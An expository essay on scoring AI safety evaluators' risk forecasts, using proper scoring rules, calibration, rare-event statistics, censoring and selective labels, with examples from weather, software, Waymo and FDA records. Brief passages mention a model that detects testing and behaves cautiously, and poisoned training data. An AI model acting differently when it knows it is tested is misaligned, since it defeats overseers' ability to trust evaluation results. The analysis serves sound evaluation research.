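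Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the decomposition in a way that makes its terms easier to understand. The derivation replaces each stated probability with the frequency later observed in its group. The calibration error is the amount by which this correction improves the score. Discrimination is the amount by which the corrected forecasts beat a constant forecast of the base rate, and uncertainty is the score of that constant forecast.

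Correcting Evaluator B's forecasts to the observed rates changes 1% to 0% and 6% to 10%, because none of the 80 systems caused harm and two of the 20 did. This improves the score from 0.0184 to 0.0180, so B's calibration error is 0.0004. A constant forecast of 2% scores 0.0196, so B's discrimination is 0.0016. C's calibration error is also 0.0004, but C's discrimination is zero because C did not distinguish between systems. By this measure B and C are equally badly calibrated, and B scores better only because B separated higher-risk systems from lower-risk ones.

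Zhu and Ebert explain that users can correct poor calibration statistically after the fact, but that this can't improve discrimination. For example, in a series of 85 rain forecasts in Brier's paper, it rained 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%, and only half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more. The forecasts were badly overconfident, but they distinguished wetter periods from drier ones, and a reader who knew the record could have adjusted the numbers.

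This kind of adjustment takes a lot of data. Anyone who corrected B's forecasts based on two harms would give 0% to the systems that B rated at 1%, and would get an infinite log score as soon as one of them caused harm. The decomposition can also mislead when the record is short. If an evaluator gives a different probability to each of eighteen systems, every group contains one system, and its observed frequency is either 0% or 100%. The formula then gives the evaluator the highest possible discrimination, whatever the forecasts were. Statisticians avoid this by grouping similar probabilities or fitting a smooth curve.

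### Skill relative to the base rate

A raw Brier score is hard to interpret because it depends heavily on how common the harm is. An evaluator who assessed only very safe systems, of which 1 in 1,000 causes harm, could average about 0.001 without any skill by giving each one a 0.1% chance of harm. That is about one-eighteenth of B's score.

A *skill score* corrects for this by comparing the evaluator with a simple reference forecast, usually the base rate:

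> skill = (reference score − evaluator's score) / reference score

A skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who only matches the reference forecast, and negative for one who does worse. Against a constant forecast of 2%, A's Brier skill is 0, B's is about 6% and C's is about −2%. With log scores, B's skill is 23%. B's figures look modest even though B narrowed both harms down to a fifth of the systems, so useful information about rare harms may still produce a small Brier skill score.

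The US National Hurricane Center uses skill scores to separate hard years from bad forecasting. The scores measure how much smaller the forecasters' error is than that of a simple statistical model, which uses past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour but no data on the state of the atmosphere. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* that the Center's three-day forecasts of wind speed in Atlantic storms were off by 15.8 knots on average in 2025, compared with 10.9 knots over the preceding five years. The forecasters' skill still rose from 43% to 50%, because several storms strengthened unusually fast and the statistical model's error rose even more, from 19.2 knots to 31.6. AI evaluators who assess the most capable models will need the same allowance for difficulty, or they will look worse than colleagues who assess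 chatbots for small shops.

The reference forecast has to be fair. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperatures, which had a clear warming trend. The forecasts' average error score was about 36% lower than that of a reference built from all the years together, but only 23% lower than that of one that also used the previous summer's temperature. The frequency of AI incidents probably has a trend too, as more agents do more work with less supervision. An evaluator could look skilful compared with an old average merely by knowing about the trend.

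Skill scores are also generally not proper, even when the underlying rule is, because they divide by a reference score that itself depends on the outcome. Suppose the reference forecast is 2% and an evaluator has made only one forecast. If no harm occurs, the reference score is 0.0004, and dividing by it greatly magnifies any error the evaluator made. If harm does occur, the reference score is 0.96, and dividing by it hardly changes the error. An evaluator who believed the risk was 5% would therefore get the best expected skill score by stating about 0.002%.

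Gneiting and Raftery note that Murphy found the gain from this kind of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. AI evaluators make few forecasts, so it would be safer to subtract the reference score and leave out the division. The rule stays proper because the subtracted amount does not depend on the evaluator's forecast.

### What a bare pass or fail reveals

Most evaluators don't state probabilities, and many certificates amount to a pass or a fail. A pass reveals only a little about what the evaluator believed.

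Suppose that wrongly approving a system that goes on to cause harm costs L, and wrongly refusing one that would have been harmless costs C. An evaluator who believes that the chance of harm is p expects approval to cost pL and refusal to cost (1 − p)C. Approval is the cheaper choice when

> p < C / (C + L)

If a wrong approval is 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold for approval is a 5% risk. A pass then shows only that the evaluator believed the risk was below 5%, whether 4.9% or one in a million. If the evaluator never states how much worse it considers a wrong approval, readers don't know the threshold either, and a pass from a cautious evaluator may mean something quite different from a pass from a relaxed one. A refusal is just as ambiguous. Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4, for instance, are consistent with a belief that the model would probably not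 help people make weapons.

Once someone has set a penalty for each kind of mistake, pass/fail decisions are easy to score by adding up the penalties. The next table shows the totals for the three evaluators, assuming that each follows the threshold and that someone finds out how the refused systems would have behaved, which is often impossible. Each wrong refusal adds 1 unit.

| Cost of a wrong approval | Approve if risk is below | A's total cost | B's total cost | C's total cost |
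|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 in 10 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 19 | 1 in 20 | 38 | 18 | 38 |
| 59 | 1 in 60 | 98 | 18 | 118 |
| 199 | 1 in 200 | 98 | 98 | 398 |

At a threshold of 1 in 10, all three evaluators approve every system, so their decisions don't distinguish them. At 1 in 20, A and C still approve everything, while B refuses the 20 riskier systems. This prevents both harms but also blocks 18 systems that would have caused none. A's calibrated 2% and C's overconfident 0% lead to different decisions only at stricter thresholds. At 1 in 200, A and B refuse all 100 systems, so B's ability to discriminate doesn't help.

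Probabilities therefore let us test an evaluator at every threshold, not just the one used for a pass/fail record. The Brier and log scores treat C so differently because they weight these thresholds differently. If the losses from the two kinds of mistake are scaled to add up to one, an evaluator's average loss across all possible thresholds is exactly half its Brier score. The Brier score gives the same weight to a threshold of 1 in 2 as to one of 1 in 1,000. The log score comes from the same calculation but gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, so a threshold of 1 in 1,000 counts about 250 times as much as one of 1 in 2. Nobody would release a system with an even chance of causing a catastrophe, so the low thresholds are what matter for the most serious certificates.

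An evaluator would have to say publicly how many harmless products it is worth blocking to prevent one disaster. This will be the difficult part in practice, because companies, customers and possible victims would give different answers. A regulator could set the ratio for everyone, which would at least make passes comparable. It is easier to ask evaluators for a probability and let each reader apply their own threshold.

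### How well calibrated people can be

Weather forecasters have shown that people can give probabilities that match how often events happen. The overconfident rain forecasts in Brier's paper date from around 1950. In 1965 the US National Weather Service began to include a probability of rain in its public forecasts nationwide, despite some initial resistance from forecasters and the public. By 1977, Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* concluded from operational and experimental programmes that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. These probabilities were the forecasters' own judgements, not the raw output of a computer model.

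The National Hurricane Center publishes a current record of the same kind. Every six hours, its forecasters estimate the chance that each area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven, in steps of ten percentage points. Cangialosi and colleagues compared 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic and 721 for the eastern Pacific in 2025 with what happened. The two-day forecasts were generally well calibrated in both regions, although Atlantic storms formed slightly more often than predicted when forecasters gave a 70–90% chance. The seven-day forecasts were less well calibrated. In the eastern Pacific they were too low across most of the range, from 10% to 80%, and the three-year record shows a similar bias.

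This is good evidence that expert judgement can be calibrated, but it is less encouraging for AI evaluators than it first appears. The same disturbance gets a new forecast every six hours, so the 664 Atlantic forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests. The forecasters also work in steps of 10 percentage points, so their record doesn't show whether anyone can distinguish 1% from 0.1%. If forecasts a week ahead are noticeably worse than those two days ahead, a certificate covering a year or more may well be worse still.

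Frequent feedback and clear outcomes made good calibration possible. A rain forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and can make another forecast that afternoon. The Hurricane Center finds out within a week whether a storm formed. Under its resolution rule, a cyclone forms at the first point where it appears as one in the Center's final reconstructed track. The Center draws up that track itself, so it judges its own forecasts, but satellite images leave it much less room for argument than investigators would have over whether a model "contributed significantly" to a disaster.

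*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) showed that forecasters who learn every earlier outcome before making their next forecast should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, forecasters predicting a set of similar events should expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent of one another. AI systems are not independent in this sense, because developers build successive models with similar methods and evaluators test them with similar tools. One mistaken assumption, such as that a model behaves the same way when it knows it is being tested, could make a whole series of certificates wrong in the same direction.

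Apollo Research's list has grown by roughly one entry every six weeks, and few if any entries have a clear outcome yet. Evaluators could get more practice by forecasting outcomes they will learn sooner, such as next month's test results, but this might not make them well calibrated about catastrophes. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people with feedback on their probability judgements, the improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

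## Why rare harms make records slow to tell good evaluators from bad

In 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. From March to May that year he had stated, usually for eight hours at a time, whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, sets out the 2,803 forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct:

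| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Nearly all of Finley's correct forecasts were for no tornado, and most of those were easy.

Finley did have some skill. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and fewer than 1% of his others. Gilbert proposed a measure that ignores correct forecasts of no tornado and subtracts the hits a random forecaster would get. Finley scores 0.22 on it. C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (55%) and subtracted the share of quiet periods in which he had raised a false alarm (3%), which gives a score of 0.52. On both measures, a perfect forecaster scores 1 and someone who never forecasts a tornado scores 0.

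But Gilbert and Peirce had 51 tornadoes to work with. If there had been none, Peirce's formula would have required dividing by zero. AI evaluators' records contain few or no catastrophic harms, and a better formula can't make up for the missing events.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an evaluator passes n systems and none of them causes harm. If each system had the same chance p of causing harm, independently of the others, the probability of this clean record was (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that the record leaves plausible, set that probability to 5%:

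> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If no harm occurs in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996.

Fifty clean certificates leave an upper limit of about 6% on the risk. The risk may well be far lower, but the record alone can't show it. An evaluator would need 3,000 cases, all clean, to show that the risk was below 0.1%.

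The same arithmetic limits tests of a single model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety benchmarks such as AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that refuses all 520 could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or 5,700 harmful answers per million similar requests.

A clean result is weaker evidence of improvement when the harm would be rare anyway. By Kaur's figures, 520 clean answers are about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, although the rate is halved in both cases. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

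### An evaluator who says 1% and one who says 0.1%

Suppose two evaluators assess the same fifty systems, each with a true 1% chance of causing serious harm. One evaluator estimates the chance at 1% for every system, and the other, who is overconfident, estimates it at 0.1%.

The chance that all fifty turn out harmless is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The most likely record therefore contains no harms at all, and it favours the wrong evaluator, because a clean record is likelier if the risk is 0.1%:

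> (0.999 / 0.99)⁵⁰ ≈ 1.6

This is weak evidence, since a reader who began with even odds on which evaluator was right would give the overconfident one a 61% chance. If exactly one system causes harm, which happens about 31% of the time, the record favours the accurate evaluator by about 6 to 1. Two or more harms favour the accurate evaluator by at least 65 to 1, but occur only 9% of the time. So a record of fifty can occasionally show that the overconfident evaluator is wrong, but it will usually make that evaluator look slightly better than the accurate one.

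To see how long a reliable comparison takes, subtract the accurate evaluator's score from the overconfident one's on each system, so that a positive difference is a gain for the accurate evaluator. Under the log score, a harm gives the accurate evaluator a gain of ln(0.01/0.001), or 2.303, and each harmless system costs 0.00905. One harm therefore outweighs about 254 harmless systems. Harms occur 1% of the time, so the average gain per system is

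> m = 0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 ≈ 0.0141

The difference varies from system to system, with a standard deviation s of 0.230. The average over n systems has a standard error of s/√n. The expected gain m equals two standard errors, a common minimum for ruling out luck, when n is (2s/m)².

| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gain for the accurate evaluator if harm occurs | 2.303 | 0.017901 |
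| Loss if no harm occurs | 0.00905 | 0.000099 |
| Average gain per system (m) | 0.0141 | 0.000081 |
| Standard deviation (s) | 0.230 | 0.00179 |
| Systems needed, (2s/m)² | about 1,070 | about 1,950 |

The Brier score needs more systems to tell the two evaluators apart because it is more lenient towards the overconfident one. Their average Brier scores would be equal if 0.55% of systems caused harm, while their average log scores would be equal at 0.39%, which is further from the true 1%. More generally, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that when one of two forecasters is exactly right, comparing their log scores is close to the most powerful test possible.

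Even these numbers are a little optimistic. With 1,070 systems, the expected gain is two standard errors, but the actual gain will fall short of that about half the time. An 80% chance of reaching two standard errors requires about 2,100 systems. A reader who knew that one of the two evaluators was exactly right could decide sooner. With 630 systems, the reader could believe the 1% evaluator if there were three or more harms and the 0.1% evaluator otherwise, and would be wrong less than 5% of the time whichever evaluator was right. In practice, readers won't know that one evaluator is exactly right, because both can be wrong.

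At its current pace, Apollo Research's list of eighteen entries would take about 130 years to reach 1,070. Even if developers together released fifty frontier models a year and one evaluator certified them all, the comparison would take 21 years. By then the evaluator's staff, its methods and the models would have changed.

The number of harms matters more than the number of certificates. In the next table, how common the harm is varies, while the overconfident evaluator is always wrong by a factor of ten.

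| True chance of harm | Overconfident evaluator says | Systems needed (log score) | Systems needed (Brier score) | Harms expected in the log-score record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 45 | 79 | 9 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,070 | 1,950 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 10,800 | 19,700 | 11 |

Under the log score, it takes roughly ten harms to expose a tenfold error at any of these rates. This makes the score a poor way to check forecasts of catastrophes, because about ten would have to happen first. It works better for forecasts of more common events, where a few dozen cases could be enough.

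### Proof by testing in software and cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. Regulators of civil airliners wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether testing could ever show that software was that reliable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993).

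They imagined an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. This observer's probability that it will run for another t hours is

> t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should give even odds on another 1,000. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer would first have to watch a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

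Someone with good reasons for confidence before the test needs less testing. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if testers want to establish even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, and can test it for only a thousand, they must more or less believe in those odds already, so the test adds very little. A certificate of extremely low risk has the same weakness, because nearly all the confidence has to come from arguments about how the system works, and a clean test record provides hardly any check on those arguments.

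Testing also finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, and engineers fix them, which leaves the faults that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A tester with one copy would almost certainly never see such a fault, but if 5,000 customers ran the program continuously, each such fault would appear about once a year among them.

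*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND research report by Kalra and Paddock, estimates how long it would take to show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

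That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' death rate were similar to that of human drivers, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, over 8.8 billion miles, to estimate it to within 20%. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, testers would need more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before release by test-driving alone. But injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so the easiest case for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without one.

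### What large exposure changes

Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost the distance in that report. By the end of June 2026, it had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo doesn't report a separate fatality rate because it still has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. At the national fatality rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in only about three deaths over that distance.

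The evidence is much clearer for lesser harms, where the gaps between Waymo's cars and human drivers are too large for luck to plausibly explain. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for which parts of each city its cars use most. Its cars were in 0.01 crashes per million miles that caused a serious injury or death, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. That is about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates were 0.67 and 3.77, or roughly 180 crashes compared with more than 1,000.

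Records that count more common harms can give strong evidence sooner, as Waymo's record in Atlanta shows. Its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there and had no serious-injury crashes. At the human rate of 0.22 per million miles, there would have been about 1.9. But a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer. Over the same miles, Waymo had about 7 crashes with any injury, while human drivers would have had about 55. That difference is far too large to be luck.

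An outside study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin than in Waymo's own analysis. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The two analyses count different crashes, so their figures are not directly comparable. Waymo's comparison also leaves out motorways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. A record of many miles is good evidence about safety in the conditions where they were driven, but much weaker evidence about safety elsewhere.

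When a system is used heavily, a single certificate can be scored against a measured rate, which is much more informative than one yes or no. Suppose one evaluator had predicted 0.02 serious crashes per million Waymo miles and another 0.2. Over 271 million miles, they would expect about 5 and 54 crashes. The actual figure was about 3, so data from one company's cars is enough to settle the disagreement. Similar comparisons could be possible for AI models that handle millions of conversations, using the measured rates of common chatbot failures or near misses that stop short of real harm.

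This does not settle how good either evaluator is at judging catastrophic risk. Lesser harms are a guide to greater ones only if the two have similar causes, and the link can be weak even for road crashes. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers did, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, so the overall reduction depends on the mix of crash types. With AI the link may be much weaker. A model that rarely gives bad medical advice could still be useful to someone building a weapon. And however many miles Waymo drives, its record can only be used to check an evaluator's judgment of one company's cars, not whether the evaluator would have spotted a dangerous competitor.

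### Judging forecasters by the disasters

When harms are rare, people can be tempted to look only at the cases where something went wrong and ask who predicted them. Newspapers did this after the financial crisis of 2007–08, and the economists who had predicted it became famous. An Italian court did something similar after an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009. In 2012 it sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years each for involuntary manslaughter over the failure to warn the public. An appeal court acquitted the scientists and reduced the official's sentence to two years, and Italy's Supreme Court upheld both decisions in 2015.

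Lerch and colleagues explain why scoring forecasters only on disasters is a bad way to find good ones. In a simulation of 10,000 cases, they compared a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information with an "extremist" who had the same information but added a large constant to every forecast. Over all the cases, the good forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Among the 5% of cases with the highest outcomes, the good forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16. The order also flipped when they used the log score, so a proper scoring rule doesn't prevent the problem if someone applies it only to the disasters.

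When harm is a yes-or-no outcome, an evaluator scored only on systems that caused harm gets a penalty of −ln p for each one, where p is the probability of harm the evaluator gave. The evaluator then does best by saying that every system is certain to cause harm. Suppose 100 systems each have a true risk of 1%, and one causes harm. On that system, an evaluator who said 1% for all of them gets a penalty of 4.6, while an alarmist who said 50% for all of them gets 0.7 and looks much better. Over all 100 systems, the penalties total 5.6 for the first evaluator and 69 for the alarmist.

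Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. An honest forecaster will look bad in public after a disaster, and the way to avoid that is to always predict disaster. The problem is worst when events are hard to predict. In their simulation, when the forecasters had good enough information, the honest forecaster scored best even on the extreme cases. Serious AI harms are probably hard to predict, so an inquiry that starts from an incident and works back to whoever signed the certificate is likely to mislead. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that merely sorting forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation, so even well-calibrated forecasts will look too low for the extreme events.

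Investigators can safely sort certificates by forecast instead, as in a calibration check. This works only if someone records the certificates of uneventful systems as carefully as those of systems that ended in a scandal. Investigators who care most about extreme outcomes can also use proper scoring rules that give those outcomes extra weight. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, though, these rules were generally no better than the ordinary log score for distinguishing a good forecaster from a bad one.

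### Pooling records

Combining short records can help in judging groups of evaluators, but not individual ones. If twenty evaluators had each certified fifty different systems, they would have 1,000 certificates between them, close to the number in the calculation above. That could show whether evaluators as a group understate risk, or whether one type, such as developers' own teams, does so more than another. A buyer choosing between two of the twenty would still have only fifty cases for each.

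The certified systems also have to be different from one another. If ten evaluators certify the same 107 models, they produce 1,070 certificates but only 107 outcomes, with about one harm among them if each model's risk is 1%. This seriously limits track records for frontier AI, where several evaluators assess the same releases.

Pooling across systems assumes that old cases are similar enough to new ones. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because each version alone has too little data. Its figures therefore describe its cars over several years, and Waymo uses other methods to decide whether a new version is ready for release. Pooling old and new AI models is harder to justify, because a model that can work alone for days could cause kinds of harm that a simple chatbot could not.

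Littlewood and Strigini considered a generous version of this argument, in which a method of building software has succeeded every time and each new project has the same chance of success. Someone who starts with no idea what that chance is, and then sees n successes in n attempts, should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability

> (n + 1) / (n + 2)

After eighteen successes and no failures, the estimated chance that the next project succeeds is 95%, and after fifty it is 98%. If an evaluator with fifty clean certificates says the next system has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the record on its own supports a figure closer to 2%. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was probably optimistic, because new projects differ from old ones and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

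Pooling also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose all fifty systems in the earlier example share one hidden flaw, which has a 1% chance of making every one of them cause harm. Each system still has a 1% risk, so the accurate evaluator's forecasts are still correct. But a clean record now happens 99% of the time and favours the overconfident evaluator by a factor of only 1.01, so the fifty certificates provide only as much evidence as one. If the flaw does cause harm, someone who counted the fifty failures as separate cases would conclude that an evaluator who said 1% had badly underestimated the risk.

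Most cases will lie between these extremes. When systems come in groups of g and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, statisticians estimate the number of independent cases that n systems are worth as

> n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

If the systems come in groups of ten, such as models that one developer built by similar methods, and outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.2, then 1,070 systems provide about as much information as 380 independent ones. Comparing the 1% and 0.1% evaluators would then take about 3,000 systems. The 0.2 is only an illustration. Estimating the real correlation would take many harms, which the records lack.

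Evaluators who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Engineers have tried to make software more reliable by asking different teams to write the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini report that this helped, but much less than it would have if the failures had been independent. The teams made similar errors, and some inputs were harder than others, so when one version failed on an input, another was more likely to fail on it too. Two AI safety evaluators could likewise both pass a dangerous model because its danger is unusually hard to detect, and the second pass would then add little evidence that the model is safe.

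Running more tests on one model can fail for the same reason. Kaur points out that if a model detects that it is being tested and switches to a single cautious way of behaving, all the results depend on that one change, and thousands of extra prompts may add almost no new information. A test that clearly separates safe models from dangerous ones is far more informative. In Kaur's illustration, a skilled attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack is then as informative as about 4,400 clean answers on a benchmark for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. But if the attack also succeeded against 90% of safe models, its failure would not help the tester tell whether the model was safe or dangerous.

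## Harms that appear late or are never observed

In the calculations so far, we assumed that somebody eventually finds out whether each certified system caused harm, but often nobody does. The harm may not have happened yet, or the developer may never have released the system. A warning may have led the developer to remove the danger, or the harm may have happened without anyone noticing. These gaps affect some evaluators more than others, so they can change which ones look good.

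### No harm yet

A certificate issued last month almost always has a clean record. If a scorer counts "no harm yet" as a success, evaluators with many recent certificates will look better than those with mostly older ones, and any evaluator can improve its record by issuing more certificates.

Statisticians call such an outcome *censored*. The scorer knows that no harm had occurred by a certain date, but not what will happen afterwards. The usual way to handle this is a survival curve, which estimates the share of systems still free of harm at each age. The standard method, named after Kaplan and Meier, divides time into intervals:

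> share harm-free at time t = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … up to t

Here nᵢ is the number of systems that are harm-free and still under observation in interval i, and dᵢ is the number that cause harm during it.

Suppose an evaluator certified 50 systems two years ago and another 50 one year ago. Two systems from each group caused harm in their first year, and three of the 48 remaining older systems did so in their second. A plain count gives 7 harms in 100 systems, or 7%. The survival curve is calculated by multiplying the share of systems that were harmless in their first year (96/100) by the share of the remaining older systems that were harmless in their second (45/48). This gives a 90% chance of no harm over two years, so the estimated two-year risk is 10%. The plain count is too low because it treats the 48 harmless newer systems as if they had already completed a second year without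 causing harm.

The same gap appears in data on real products. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to its recall records. By November 2024, manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. On the survival curve, the risk of recall is 3.4% within one year of clearance, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. Judging the FDA's reviewers one year after clearance would therefore miss more than half of the devices that manufacturers recall within five years.

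Problems with drugs take longer to emerge. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. About a third later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new warning of the FDA's most prominent kind or an official safety communication. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. According to MDedge, most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, so rare or slow harms may appear only after approval.

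Even a median of 4.2 years is probably too short, because it covers only the drugs whose problems have already surfaced. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 458 days between approval and recall, which is probably also too short because it covers only the 43 of 903 devices that manufacturers had recalled by August 2024.

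The simplest fair way to compare certificates is to assess each one over the same period after it was issued. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues did this in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* for 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, to see whether a 2007 law that strengthened the FDA's safety powers had made a difference. Within five years of approval, the FDA had taken safety action on 20.7% of the drugs it approved before the law took effect and 14.4% of those it approved afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. The fixed window makes the groups comparable but leaves out later actions. Of the 130 drugs with any safety action during the study, 39 had their first after the fifth year.

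Evaluators of AI systems could state the chance of harm within three months, six months and a year, so that a scorer could score each period as it ends without waiting for the later ones. Survival curves also allow early estimates, but they assume that newer systems will behave as older ones did at the same age, which is doubtful when each AI model can do more than the last. The curves are also misleading if developers withdraw models at the first sign of trouble, because the riskiest systems then drop out of view.

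AI models don't stay in use for long. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates a median service life of 16 months for 141 dated versions of text models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, treating versions still on offer as censored. GPT-5 is typical, with its release in August 2025 and its retirement scheduled for December 2026 (*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, 2026). Most use ends much sooner. On a marketplace where developers can easily switch models, the typical version's share of revenue fell to half its peak after 2.3 months and to a hundredth of its peak after twelve.

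The median wait for a drug's first safety event is therefore about three times as long as a model version's whole service life. The short service life makes it easier to score harms that happen while people use a model, because most of the exposure is over within a year and scorers can close the case once the model is retired. This doesn't apply to models whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can retire those. Slow harms, such as the effects of poisoned training data, may appear only when the developer no longer offers the model and investigators can't easily run it. By then it is too late for the outcome to help anyone decide whether to use that version, though it can still affect how far people trust the evaluator's next certificate.

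Slow reporting adds to the delay. American manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions within 30 days of learning of them. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4.4 million such reports, of which 9.1% arrived after more than 180 days. Three manufacturers accounted for over half of the late reports. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on the highest-risk class of devices were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class. A scorer who stops counting reports early will therefore tend to overrate the riskiest products and the slowest reporters. The resolution rule should allow time for late reports. The illustrative forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 did this by giving investigators six months after the deadline for harm.

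### Systems that nobody releases

If an evaluator refuses to certify a system and the developer holds it back, nobody learns whether it would have caused harm. Wrong refusals therefore go undetected, even though a wrong approval can end in a scandal.

Evaluator B, from the earlier example of 100 systems, refused the 20 riskiest, and 18 of those refusals were mistakes. In practice nobody would know about those mistakes, and B's visible record would be 80 harmless approvals. An evaluator who refused 99 of the 100 systems would probably have an equally clean record. Nobody could properly check B's calibration either, because outcomes would exist only for the systems B rated at 1%, not for those it rated at 6%.

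*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) studies cases where a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. In bail decisions, for example, only defendants released before trial can fail to appear in court, so court records don't show how detained defendants would have behaved. Researchers can try to fill the gap by comparing detained defendants with similar released ones. But judges may also have reacted to things nobody wrote down, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden factors makes evaluations misleading.

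One partial solution is to compare lenient and strict evaluators. Suppose two evaluators each receive 100 systems, drawn at random from the same pool. The lenient evaluator approves 90, of which 9 cause harm. The strict evaluator approves 70, of which 3 cause harm. Since the two groups started out alike, the strict evaluator's 20 extra refusals probably prevented about 6 harms and blocked about 14 harmless systems. The comparison doesn't identify those 14 systems, but it gives an estimate of wrong refusals, which otherwise go unobserved.

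Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a related method called *contraction*, which doesn't require the scorer to guess what a refused system would have done. It would test a third evaluator on the 90 systems that the lenient evaluator approved. The third evaluator gives each system a probability of harm, without knowing the outcomes. The scorer then removes the 20 that the third evaluator considered riskiest, which leaves 70, as many as the strict evaluator approved. If only one of the 70 caused harm, the third evaluator did better than the strict one while approving as many systems, though with numbers this small, the difference could easily be luck.

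These comparisons work only if the evaluators receive similar cases. AI developers usually choose their own evaluators, and developers with something to hide may prefer lenient ones. Subtracting one record from the other also assumes that the strict evaluator would refuse everything the lenient one refuses, which won't hold if they look for different dangers. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows that even a weaker version of this assumption fails for judges who receive equally good evidence about dangerous and harmless defendants and have no strong presumption either way.

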